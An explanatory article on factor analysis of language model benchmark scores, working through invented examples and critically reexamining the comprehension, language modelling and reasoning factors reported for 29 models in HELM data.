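# Distinct factors beyond general ability in language model benchmark data

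## How benchmark scores are turned into factors

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904 to study human intelligence, and Louis Thurstone extended it in the 1930s to cases with several underlying abilities. Since 2023 researchers have applied the method to large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. These models can answer questions, summarise articles or write code. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

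A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, and a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. Researchers disagree about the remaining variation. Some analyses find separate dimensions for comprehension, reasoning, coding or instruction following, while others find little beyond the first dimension. The disagreement comes partly from the data and partly from the choices analysts make when turning benchmark scores into factors.

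### The score matrix

The analysis starts with a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark or task. The models take the place of human test-takers in psychology, and the tasks take the place of the tests. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, describe the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive. The method requires columns of scores that vary together, but no assumptions about minds.

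Factor analysis uses only the differences between models' scores, so a task on which every model scores 90% contributes nothing, however hard people find it. A factor therefore describes how the models in a sample differ from one another, not a component inside any one of them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, adds that language models are an unusual population because developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and because models, unlike people, have a known size that strongly affects most of their scores.

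Five sources of scores recur in the analyses:

- HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a suite of tasks that range from news summaries to school mathematics. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, used 29 models and 27 of its tasks for the first factor analysis of language models.
- Version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models by the company Hugging Face, opened in summer 2023. Dataku's *The LLM leaderboard is dead, long live the leaderboard* lists its six benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), HellaSwag (plausible continuations), ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common false beliefs), WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).
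- Version 2 replaced these in June 2024 with harder material: BIG-Bench Hard, IFEval, the hardest level of the competition problems in MATH, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the multi-step stories of MuSR, and MMLU-Pro. It held results for 4,576 models when it closed to submissions in March 2025.
- BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH, consists of 23 varied tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when its creators selected them. One task asks for the value of a logical expression, another for the sarcastic sentence in a pair.
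- IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

Analysts usually rescale each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes differences in units and the effects of some scoring choices made by leaderboard operators. For example, Hugging Face explains in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that version 2 of its leaderboard sets the zero point of multiple-choice scores at the level of random guessing. This changes each model's average by changing how much each benchmark counts toward it, but a linear rescaling of a single task's scores does not change its correlations with other tasks.

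### Why the correlations matter

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely models' scores on two tasks rise and fall together. Burnell and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks in the HELM data. A few pairs had correlations near zero, such as TruthfulQA and BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, at −0.05. Kearns found an average rank correlation of 0.64 among 19 BBH tasks across 4,395 models. Those correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, with the highest between two tasks that ask for the attributes of objects in a list.

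Smaller tables look similar at first glance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 15 correlations among six benchmarks, all positive, although code generation (HumanEval) and hard general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) correlate at only 0.04. The paper required a minimum of five models to report a correlation, which is too few for any single value to be reliable.

Psychologists have known about this pattern of positive correlations in human test scores for over a century and call it the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, note that the largest factor in human data usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test performance. In language model data, the largest factor often accounts for 60% or more. Positive correlations alone don't show how many abilities underlie the scores. To find out, an analyst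 has to look at which correlations are higher than others.

### The factor model

The common-factor model treats each score as the sum of what a task shares with other tasks and what belongs to that task alone. For one model's scores it reads

x = Lf + e

In the equation x = Lf + e, x lists a language model's standardised scores on p tasks, and f lists its values on k unobserved factors, where k is less than p. L is a table of loadings with p rows and k columns, and each loading measures how strongly one task depends on one factor. The last term, e, contains one error for each task.

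The errors are assumed not to correlate with the factors or with each other, so two tasks can correlate only through the factors. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the correlation between tasks i and j is the sum, over all factors, of the loading of i times the loading of j. If the factors are correlated, the formula in matrix form is R = LΦLᵀ + Ψ, where R is the correlation matrix of the tasks, L is the matrix of loadings, Φ is the correlation matrix of the factors, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of error variances.

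The communality of a task is the share of its variance that the common factors explain. When the factors are uncorrelated, it equals the sum of the task's squared loadings. The uniqueness is the remaining share, 1 minus the communality. It combines variance from skills that no other task in the table requires with measurement error, and the factor model cannot separate the two. For language models, measurement error includes the effects of prompt wording and required answer format, both of which can change a score considerably.

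In an invented example, a very large sample of models completes six tasks, three that test reading and three that test arithmetic. Scores on any two tasks from the same group correlate at 0.8, and scores on any two from different groups correlate at 0.6. All 15 correlations are positive and high, as in real benchmark data, but those within a group are modestly higher.

A single factor cannot reproduce this table. The best-fitting one gives each task a loading of 0.825, which implies a correlation of 0.825 × 0.825 = 0.68 for every pair. That is 0.12 too low within a group and 0.08 too high between groups. Two factors reproduce the table if they correlate. Each reading task has a loading of 0.894 on a reading factor and zero on an arithmetic factor, the arithmetic tasks have the reverse, and the two factors correlate at 0.75. The implied correlation is 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.8 within a group and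 0.894 × 0.75 × 0.894 = 0.6 between groups. Each task has a communality of 0.8 and a uniqueness of 0.2.

With real data, an analyst has to estimate the loadings. Maimon and colleagues used principal axis factoring, which searches for the loadings and uniquenesses that bring the implied correlations as close as possible to the observed ones. It starts with a guess at the communalities, puts them on the diagonal of the correlation matrix in place of the 1s, extracts factors, calculates new communalities from the loadings, and repeats until the communalities barely change. Burnell and colleagues instead used maximum likelihood, which looks for the loadings that make the observed data most probable.

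Both of these analyses are exploratory, meaning that every task may load on every factor and the loadings are estimated from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher fixes certain loadings at zero in advance, for example by assuming that arithmetic tasks do not load on the reading factor, and then tests whether the restricted model still fits. Ilić and Gignac used a confirmatory analysis and specified abilities from a theory of human cognition.

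### Principal components leave no room for error

Many papers on benchmark data use principal component analysis, and some call the result a factor. Principal component analysis and factor analysis start from the same table of scores and often give similar-looking output, but they have different purposes. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, with weights chosen to make its variance as large as possible. The next component does the same for the remaining variance. The variance a component captures is its eigenvalue, in units where each task contributes 1, so the eigenvalues of a six-task table add up to 6.

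In the example, the largest component is the plain average of all six tasks. Its eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the correlation matrix, which is 1 for the task itself plus 2 × 0.8 for the other tasks in its group and 3 × 0.6 for the tasks in the other group, or 4.4 in total. This component accounts for 4.4/6, or 73%, of the variance. The second component contrasts reading with arithmetic and has an eigenvalue of 1 + 1.6 − 1.8 = 0.8. The other four have eigenvalues of 0.2 each.

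Kearns shows that component analysis is the factor model with the error term set to zero, so it treats all variance as common variance. For the same reason, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) rejects components for studying what benchmarks measure. A component includes the noise of individual benchmarks along with whatever they share.

In the six-task table, two components together capture 5.2/6, or 87%, of the variance, although the tasks share only 80%. They also imply a correlation of 0.867 within each group, where the true value is 0.8. Both figures are too high because the components include some of the variance unique to each task.

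This need not be a problem for a researcher who only wants to compress a table or forecast new scores. It matters more when someone interprets a component as an ability, especially a smaller component, which can depend largely on one unusual task. Maimon and colleagues compared the two methods on 44 tasks and found limited agreement beyond the strongest dimension.

### How many factors to keep

Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) say that choosing the number of factors is probably the most critical subjective decision in factor analysis. Analysts have several rules for this, which can give different answers for the same data.

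Kaiser's rule, the oldest rule in common use for choosing the number of components, retains every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component should capture more variance than a single task contributes. According to slides on the history of the problem from the journal Psychometrika, the statistician Chet Harris mockingly gave the name "Little Jiffy" to Kaiser's full procedure of extracting principal components, keeping those with eigenvalues above 1, and applying a standard rotation. For the six tasks, the rule retains one component, since only one eigenvalue, 4.4, is above 1. The analyst would report a single dimension with 73% of the variance and omit the gap between 0.8 and 0.6.

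Adding tasks would make the second factor reappear. With five tasks in each group and the same correlations (0.8 within a group and 0.6 between groups), the second eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.6 = 1.2. This is above 1, so Kaiser's rule keeps two factors, although the underlying abilities still correlate at 0.75. Finding only one factor in a short list of benchmarks is therefore weak evidence against a second ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* applies the rule to five benchmarks and 19 models and keeps one component, which explains 90% of the variance. The rule was unlikely to detect a distinct ability behind one or two of those benchmarks.

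Kaiser's rule also regularly retains too many factors. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* attributes this to the fact that even random numbers produce some eigenvalues above 1 in a finite sample. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers (100 in the *Exploratory Graph Analysis* paper), each the same size as the real one, and calculates their eigenvalues. A factor is kept only while its real eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding random value, usually the mean or 95th percentile across the random tables.

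This test is stricter when there are fewer models. For p tasks and n models, the largest eigenvalue of pure noise is roughly (1 + √(p/n))². That is about 3.9 for the HELM table, which has 27 tasks and 29 models. With 19 tasks and 4,395 models, it is about 1.14, so even fairly weak factors pass.

The published results fit this picture, at least loosely:

| Analysis | Tasks and models | Share of the largest dimension | Factors under parallel analysis |
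|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 10 benchmarks, 156 models | 75% | 1 |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) | responses across many benchmarks | almost 70% | up to 3 |
| Kearns | 19 BBH tasks, 4,395 models | 62% | 5 |

The largest dimension has similar weight in all three, but the number of dimensions ranges from one to five. The ten-benchmark case can be compared with the ten-task version of the invented example. With 156 models, the second random eigenvalue would be about 1.3, above the real one of 1.2, so parallel analysis of the components would miss the second ability. With several thousand models, it would find it. Parallel analysis tests whether a dimension exceeds chance, and the result is only weak evidence of whether that dimension is large or important.

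The rule's result can also depend on which matrix the analyst uses. If the analyst replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the six-task table with communalities of 0.8, the eigenvalues become 4.2, 0.6 and four zeros. Random data treated the same way have eigenvalues near zero in a large sample, so the second factor now stands out clearly. Even so, *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* uses the version with 1s on the diagonal, because it has often done better in simulations.

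Other rules use fit, which is how closely a factor model reproduces the observed correlations. Two indices of fit are common. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a null model in which no tasks correlate. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit per degree of freedom, so adding parameters that explain little does not improve it, and 0 is perfect. By the conventions Kearns collects, a model is acceptable with a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.10, and excellent with a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06. These thresholds are rules of thumb from research on human subjects.

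In a very large sample, a one-factor model of the six-task table has a CFI of about 0.81 and an RMSEA of about 0.33. Both values indicate poor fit, even though Kaiser's rule retains only one dimension and that dimension accounts for 73% of the variance. A model with two correlated factors has a CFI of 1 and an RMSEA of 0. Component analysis can't test fit this way because it has no error term and no hypothesis about where the correlations come from.

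The Hull method uses model fit to choose the number of factors. Navarro-Gonzalez and Lorenzo-Seva describe the steps in their software's documentation. The analyst fits solutions with increasing numbers of factors, plots each one's fit against its degrees of freedom, and looks for the elbow, the point after which more factors improve fit only slightly. For the six tasks, the CFI rises from 0 to 0.81 with one factor and to 1, its maximum, with two, so the elbow is at two. Lorenzo-Seva and two other statisticians devised the method, and in their own simulations it recovered the number of major factors better than the other rules they selected.

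Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, not parallel analysis as Kearns states, and obtained three factors from HELM. The fit was poor by the conventions above (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), which they attributed to the small number of language models.

No rule always gives the fewest factors. *Psychometric evaluation of the Bangla-Translated Rotter's Internal-External Scale*, a study of a personality questionnaire, found two factors with parallel analysis and one with the Hull method, the reverse of the six-task example, and tested both solutions. Another approach is to choose the number of factors that predicts best. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* uses its three dimensions in an item response model, which calculates the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. In some of its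 experiments, two dimensions predicted held-out scores better than three, and in others more than three did.

### Rotation

Even when the number of factors is fixed, infinitely many sets of loadings imply the same correlations, because an analyst can choose different axes for the space the factors span. Choosing these axes is called rotation. Researchers usually pick the solution that is easiest to interpret, typically one in which each task has a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the others.

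The calculation gives two factors for the six tasks. Every task loads at 0.837 on the first factor, which accounts for 70% of the variance. The second accounts for 10%, with the reading tasks loading at 0.316 and the arithmetic tasks at −0.316. It contrasts the two kinds of task, so a model's position on it shows whether the model leans towards reading or arithmetic, given its overall level. The negative loadings do not mean that arithmetic skill makes models worse at anything.

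An orthogonal rotation turns the axes but keeps the factors uncorrelated. The most common one, varimax, gives reading tasks a loading of 0.815 on one factor and 0.368 on the other, with the reverse for arithmetic. The fit is still perfect, but each factor now explains 40% of the variance, so neither dominates. The correlation between the two abilities now shows only in the secondary loadings of 0.368. *One Capability or Many?* objects that where a strong general factor exists, varimax spreads it over axes that are independent only because the analyst required it.

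An oblique rotation, such as oblimin, lets the factors correlate. Here it recovers the clean pattern, with loadings of 0.894 and 0 and a correlation of 0.75 between the factors. It seems the better default for benchmark scores, because abilities are clearly correlated, and a researcher who uses it loses little if they turn out not to be. Burnell and colleagues chose oblimin and report that varimax gave very similar factors on HELM. Maimon and colleagues by convention treated skills as uncorrelated, so their eight factors cannot show how much the skills depend on one another.

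### Three ways to represent general ability

Researchers who speak of a general factor in language models may mean any of three constructions.

The simplest measure of general ability is the largest component, or the largest factor before rotation. It is an average of all the benchmark scores with slightly unequal weights, and it will look general in any table where all the correlations between benchmarks are positive.

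Another option is to keep several correlated factors. General ability is then reflected in the correlations between them (0.75 in the example). An analyst can also explain these correlations with a higher-order factor, a general ability on which the reading and arithmetic abilities depend.

In the remaining construction, the bifactor model, every task loads on both a general factor and a specific factor for its group, and none of the factors correlate. *AI Cartography* (2026) fits such a model to individual benchmark questions, with one specific factor for each benchmark, to measure how much information each benchmark adds beyond general ability. The paper acknowledges that real capabilities are probably correlated.

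A bifactor model with general loadings of 0.775 and specific loadings of 0.447 fits the correlations among the six tasks exactly. Two tasks in the same group share both the general factor and a specific factor, so their implied correlation is 0.775² + 0.447² ≈ 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Tasks in different groups share only the general factor, so their implied correlation is 0.775² ≈ 0.6.

| Description of the six tasks | Loadings of a reading task | Implied correlation within a group | Implied correlation between groups |
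|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.856 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| One factor | 0.825 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Two components | 0.856 and 0.365 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Two uncorrelated factors (varimax) | 0.815 and 0.368 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Two factors correlated at 0.75 | 0.894 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| General factor plus specific factors | 0.775 and 0.447 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The last three rows describe the same table equally well. One research team could truthfully report two distinct abilities, while another could report a general factor that explains 60% of the variance and specific factors that explain 20%. A third, using component analysis and Kaiser's rule, would report a single dimension that explains 73%. "One factor" and "several factors" often describe the same scores, so a reader comparing papers has to look at the loadings and the correlations between factors before the reported number of factors.

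The correlated and bifactor descriptions match because the bifactor loadings can be calculated from the correlated factors. Suppose that a higher-order factor, general ability, accounts for the correlation of 0.75, and that each ability loads on it equally, at √0.75 = 0.866. A reading task's bifactor loading on general ability is then 0.894 × 0.866 = 0.775. The part of reading ability that general ability doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the task's bifactor loading on that part is 0.894 × 0.5 = 0.447.

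Real data can distinguish the bifactor model from the higher-order model, because the higher-order model requires the ratio of general to specific loading to be the same for every task within a group. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reports that the bifactor model fit better in more than 90% of comparisons on human mental tests, and discusses violations of this requirement as an explanation. But the bifactor model has more parameters, so its better fit is only modest evidence that abilities really have that form.

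Having only two groups of tasks creates a further ambiguity. A model with general loadings of 0.894 for reading tasks and 0.671 for arithmetic tasks, plus a specific factor for arithmetic alone with loadings of 0.592, also reproduces all 15 correlations. In this model, the "general" factor is reading ability. To identify the general factor from the data, an analyst needs at least three groups of tasks or an assumption such as equal loadings.

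Research on mental illness gives some idea of how much the choice of method matters. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* extracted a general factor from one data set in seven ways. Scores from the one-factor model, the higher-order model and two of the bifactor models correlated with one another at 0.95 or more. Two other bifactor models weighted the general factor towards one family of symptoms, and their scores correlated with the rest at 0.69 to 0.92.

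Specific factors are harder to interpret than general ones. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* points out that when the bifactor and higher-order models are restatements of each other, the specific factors are residuals, meaning what remains of an ability after general ability has been subtracted. Suppose a language model scores one standard deviation above average on all three reading tasks and exactly average on all three arithmetic tasks. With two correlated factors, its estimated values are 0.95 for reading and 0.11 for arithmetic, so it looks like a strong reader with ordinary arithmetic. In the bifactor description, the same scores give 0.53 for general ability, 0.99 for the reading factor and −0.69 for the arithmetic factor. The negative value means only that the language model is worse at arithmetic than its general ability would predict.

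## Comprehension, language modelling and reasoning in the HELM scores

Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the HELM scores of 29 models, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. They concluded that language models have several distinct abilities rather than one. The evidence is weaker for two of these factors, because a handful of unusual models produce much of the variation on them.

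### Models, tasks and correlations

The 29 models date from 2020 to early 2023 and range in size from a few hundred million to 530 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Eight developers built them, but OpenAI and Cohere account for 17 of the 29, and many are different sizes or versions of the same model. The OpenAI models are four GPT-3 models and five InstructGPT models, which had instruction tuning, further training to follow requests instead of only continuing text. Related models tend to have similar strengths, so the sample provides less information than 29 unrelated models would.

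HELM gives every model the same prompts, normally with five solved examples (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022). Burnell and colleagues labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to require, such as inductive reasoning or domain knowledge. According to Kearns, Burnell, a cognitive scientist, chose the labels.

The average correlation between tasks is 0.56 (the median is 0.60), a little higher than the usual average of 0.45 to 0.50 that *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* gives for human cognitive tests. Some pairs of tasks correlate much more strongly. GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, correlates at 0.97 with BBQ, a test of social bias, and HellaSwag correlates at 0.97 with NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts. But BBQ and HellaSwag correlate at only 0.41, and BBQ correlates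 at 0.04 to 0.27 with the four tasks that test text prediction or grammar. Burnell and colleagues also found that correlations were generally highest between tasks with the same label, which is some evidence that the labels are meaningful.

### The three factors

Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method and kept three factors, although a plot of the eigenvalues was also consistent with four. The table shows the loadings of 21 of the 27 tasks in their maximum likelihood solution, after oblimin rotation. The last column comes from a separate Bayesian analysis, which assigns each task to at most one factor (C for comprehension, L for language modelling, R for reasoning).

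| Task | What the model has to do | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Summarise a BBC article | 0.91 | 0.05 | −0.09 | C 0.84 |
| HellaSwag | Choose a plausible continuation | 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.04 | C 0.93 |
| NarrativeQA | Answer questions about a book or script | 0.86 | 0.25 | −0.05 | C 0.68 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Summarise a news article | 0.85 | −0.40 | 0.03 | C 0.47 |
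| IMDB | Judge whether a film review is positive | 0.84 | −0.02 | −0.33 | C 0.33 |
| WikiFact | Recall facts | 0.82 | −0.08 | 0.26 | C 0.78 |
| TwitterAAE | Predict the text of tweets | −0.09 | 1.00 | 0.01 | L 0.94 |
| ICE | Predict text in regional varieties of English | 0.17 | 0.90 | −0.02 | L 0.97 |
| The Pile | Predict text from varied sources | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.07 | L 0.96 |
| BLiMP | Prefer grammatical sentences | 0.03 | 0.80 | −0.09 | L 0.82 |
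| TruthfulQA | Avoid common false beliefs | −0.15 | −0.06 | 1.03 | R 1.00 |
| BBQ | Answer questions about social groups | −0.02 | −0.06 | 1.01 | R 1.06 |
| GSM8K | Solve arithmetic word problems | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 | R 0.87 |
| Synthetic reasoning (language) | Solve pattern puzzles in words | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.88 | R 0.80 |
| MATH | Solve competition problems | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.86 | R 0.84 |
| CivilComments | Recognise toxic comments | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.83 | R 0.67 |
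| MMLU | Answer exam questions | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.64 | R 0.95 |
| LegalSupport | Pick the court case that supports an argument | 0.47 | −0.16 | 0.48 | R 0.32 |
| bAbI | Answer questions about very simple stories | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.40 | C 0.69 |
| Dyck | Close a sequence of brackets | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.28 | C 0.59 |
| LSAT | Solve logic puzzles from a law school test | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.46 | none |

Five of the remaining six tasks load mainly on comprehension, at 0.60 to 0.80: the question-answering sets NaturalQuestions, OpenbookQA, QuAC and BoolQ, and the text classification set RAFT. The sixth, an abstract version of synthetic reasoning, loads at 0.74 on reasoning. A few loadings in the maximum likelihood solution exceed 1. This can happen when factors correlate, because loadings are then regression weights rather than correlations.

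Together the three factors explain about 82% of the variance. Recalculating their shares from the loadings and the correlations between factors gives 33% for comprehension, 31% for reasoning and 17% for language modelling. The paper's table lists the same shares under F1, F2 and F3, although F2 is language modelling everywhere else in the paper. The table apparently orders the factors by size, since a 31% share is hard to believe for language modelling, which has high loadings on only four tasks.

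Comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. Reasoning and language modelling correlate at 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.53, so it is unclear whether these two are related.

Burnell and colleagues attribute the model's poor fit to the small sample, which is at least part of the reason. Bartlett's standard small-sample correction implies that even a correct three-factor model would have an RMSEA of roughly 0.16 with 27 tasks and 29 language models. The conventional limit of 0.10 is therefore too strict here. The observed RMSEA of 0.26 is still well above 0.16, so the three factors may also miss some real structure.

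### The Bayesian analysis

Because the sample was small and the fit was poor, Burnell and colleagues ran the Bayesian analysis as a check. The method, developed by the economist Gabriella Conti and colleagues, estimates the number of factors along with the loadings. It also gave three as the most probable number of factors and grouped most tasks the same way.

Burnell and colleagues name LSAT as the main exception. The Bayesian analysis doesn't assign it to any of the three factors, while the maximum likelihood solution gives it a reasoning loading of 0.46. These results differ less than they appear to, because even in the maximum likelihood solution the factors explain only about 21% of the variance in LSAT scores. Most of the variation between models on this task therefore comes from either noise or a skill that no other task requires. LSAT's highest correlation with any other task is 0.46.

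The two solutions also differ on Dyck, which loads most on language modelling in one and belongs to comprehension in the other. IMDB's comprehension loading drops from 0.84 to 0.33, and CNN/DailyMail's from 0.85 to 0.47. MMLU and LegalSupport load on both comprehension and reasoning under maximum likelihood, but only on reasoning in the Bayesian solution, because that method allows each task to load on only one factor.

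The two methods agree, so the three groups do not depend on one estimation technique. Both methods use the same scores from the same 29 models, so their agreement isn't a replication. If a few unusual models create a pattern in those scores, it will appear in both results.

### Tasks on unexpected factors

Burnell and colleagues were surprised by some of the tasks on the reasoning factor. TruthfulQA, which they had labelled as domain knowledge, has the highest reasoning loading, and BBQ has the second highest. BBQ gives the model a short context and a question about people from different social groups, with three possible answers, one of them always "unknown". Burnell and colleagues suggest that both tasks require a model to work out the answer on the spot and resist a misleading association from its training.

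HELM's own results fit this explanation badly. Liang and colleagues found that the three most accurate models on BBQ were the only ones whose biases matched common social prejudices when the context left the answer open. Two of them, text-davinci-002 (an InstructGPT model) and the 530-billion-parameter TNLG v2, are in the sample of 29. If high accuracy on BBQ came from resisting stored associations, these models should have shown less of this bias. Resisting associations might still matter for questions with a clear answer, where Liang and colleagues found no similarly clear trend.

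CivilComments is another unexpected member of the reasoning factor. Burnell and colleagues labelled it as comprehension, but it loads at 0.83 on reasoning and only 0.11 on comprehension. Most models in HELM did badly on it. Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT was among the most accurate models across all of HELM's tasks, but scored 50.1% on CivilComments, about the same as guessing. When most models guess, the few that do better determine the task's correlations. CivilComments may have joined the reasoning factor because the same few models did well on both, whatever skill the task requires.

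Two tasks labelled as deductive reasoning, bAbI and Dyck, load weakly on the reasoning factor. Burnell and colleagues take this as a sign that the factor reflects complex inductive reasoning, the ability to find a rule from examples. But GSM8K and MATH load on it at 0.96 and 0.86, and solving a word problem step by step is at least as deductive as following a simple story. Difficulty seems to explain the loadings better, since most models solved few GSM8K problems, while bAbI's stories are very simple.

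The name "comprehension" is also questionable. WikiFact tests recall of facts and loads at 0.82, so "knowledge" would describe part of the factor just as well. XSUM has the highest loading, but Liang and colleagues report that automatic scores on XSUM and CNN/DailyMail largely fail to reflect the differences in summary quality they observed, so a model with a high XSUM score does not necessarily write good summaries. Later analyses with other models have grouped some of these tasks differently.

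### How a few models carry two of the factors

Burnell and colleagues published each model's estimated score on each factor. The scores on a factor have a mean of zero, so the sum of their squares measures how much the models differ on that factor, and each model's squared score is its contribution to the sum. If all 29 models contributed equally, any two would account for about 7% of it.

On the reasoning factor, the two InstructGPT davinci models, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, score 3.58 and 3.11. Together they account for 78% of the sum of squared scores. The next highest model, Anthropic-LM, scores 1.04, and fifteen of the others score between −0.60 and −0.42.

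The language modelling factor depends even more on a single model, InstructGPT ada, which has a score of −4.00 and accounts for 56% of the sum of squares. The comprehension factor is more evenly spread, with the two lowest-scoring models, Cohere small and GPT-3 ada, together accounting for 35%.

Outliers like these can create a factor by themselves. On reasoning, the two davinci models lead the average of the other 27 by 8.7 times the standard deviation among those 27. If they had the same lead on two tasks, and the other models' scores on those tasks were uncorrelated, the two tasks would still correlate at 0.83 across all 29 models. The lead on a single task is probably smaller in most cases, because single tasks are noisier than factor scores, but a smaller lead has the same kind of effect.

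The original HELM results suggest that this did happen. Liang and colleagues tested the older davinci model, text-davinci-002, and found large leads over all other text models on four tasks:

- 89.5% on BBQ, against at most 48.4%
- 62.0% on TruthfulQA, against at most 36.2%
- 35.0% on GSM8K, against at most 16%
- 65.1% on synthetic reasoning in words, against at most 29.4%

These are the four tasks with the highest loadings on the reasoning factor. A test of social bias and a set of arithmetic problems can correlate at 0.97 if two models are far ahead on both.

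The davinci models were much better at these tasks, and a new ability might well appear in only a few models at first. But these two closely related models differ from the rest in many ways, so their lead cannot show that the four tasks draw on a single ability, or that this ability is separate from comprehension in other models. Among the remaining 27 models, the published reasoning and comprehension scores correlate at 0.63, compared with about 0.5 in the full sample. A proper test would estimate the factors again without the two davinci models.

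The spread of the language modelling scores depends less on a few models than the spread of the reasoning scores does. The standard deviation of the language modelling scores falls from about 1 to 0.67 without InstructGPT ada, while that of the reasoning scores falls to 0.42 without the davinci models.

### Relations to size and instruction tuning

Burnell and colleagues compared the factor scores with three properties of the models. The table gives the correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

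| Property | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (logarithm of parameters) | 0.70 (0.46 to 0.85) | 0.49 (0.16 to 0.72) | 0.51 (0.19 to 0.73) |
| Instruction tuning | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.54) | −0.50 (−0.72 to −0.17) | 0.44 (0.11 to 0.69) |
| Amount of training text | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.44) | 0.11 (−0.36 to 0.54) | 0.08 (−0.38 to 0.52) |

Larger models score higher on all three factors. Burnell and colleagues say that size matters most for comprehension, but the intervals overlap so much that this difference could be chance. They also list the OpenAI models ada, babbage and curie at 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, while Liang and colleagues' HELM paper gives 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion. Since ada and babbage are among the weakest models on comprehension, using the smaller figures would probably raise comprehension's correlation with size even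 further. Kearns suspects that factors like comprehension largely reflect model size.

The amount of training text shows no clear relation to any factor. Burnell and colleagues point out that this amount varied little across the models, so the result is weak evidence about whether more training helps.

The best argument that the factors are distinct is that instruction tuning goes with higher scores on one and lower scores on another, which should not happen if all three measured the same ability. Burnell and colleagues find this pattern logical because instruction tuning moves a model away from predicting text and towards doing what the user asks. They warn that a change that improves one ability may damage another.

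A correlation across 29 models cannot separate the effect of instruction tuning from other differences between developers. OpenAI used the same four names for its GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, which allows a closer comparison. Each cell shows the GPT-3 score followed by the InstructGPT score.

| Model | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | −2.22, −2.02 | −0.51, −4.00 | −0.57, −0.54 |
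| babbage | −1.38, −1.20 | −0.14, −1.65 | −0.57, −0.58 |
| curie | −0.34, −0.19 | 0.10, −0.99 | −0.44, −0.49 |
| davinci (version 002) | 0.69, 1.04 | 0.13, 0.45 | −0.02, 3.11 |

The language modelling score is lower for the tuned model in three of the four pairs, and the drop is largest for ada. Burnell and colleagues speculate that instruction tuning the smallest models damages what they had already learned. Cohere's Command models, which were also instruction-tuned, score 0.3 to 0.4 lower on language modelling than the November 2022 Cohere models of about the same size. Instruction tuning therefore goes with a lower language modelling score in five of six pairs, so the negative relation does not depend on ada alone, although ada makes the correlation look larger.

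The evidence is much weaker for reasoning. The ada, babbage and curie pairs show almost no difference. The smaller Command model gains only 0.12, the larger one 0.51, and davinci 3.13. The correlation of 0.44 therefore comes mostly from the two davinci models. Liang and colleagues note that very little is known about how OpenAI built text-davinci-002, so something other than instruction tuning may explain its lead.

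### Is language modelling an ability or a way of scoring?

HELM scores three of the four tasks on the language modelling factor in bits per byte. The model assigns a probability to each successive piece of an existing text. Bits per byte converts these probabilities into a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, averaged over its length, so lower is better. The fourth task, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one word and counts how often the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

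All four tasks therefore use the probabilities that a model assigns to existing text, so the model does not have to understand a request or produce an answer. This could set them apart from tasks such as question answering and summarisation, even if all of them required the same knowledge of language. Instruction tuning would then lower the scores by changing the probabilities, without necessarily making the model worse with language. Unlike an error rate, bits per byte also has no upper limit, which helps explain how InstructGPT ada could fall so far behind.

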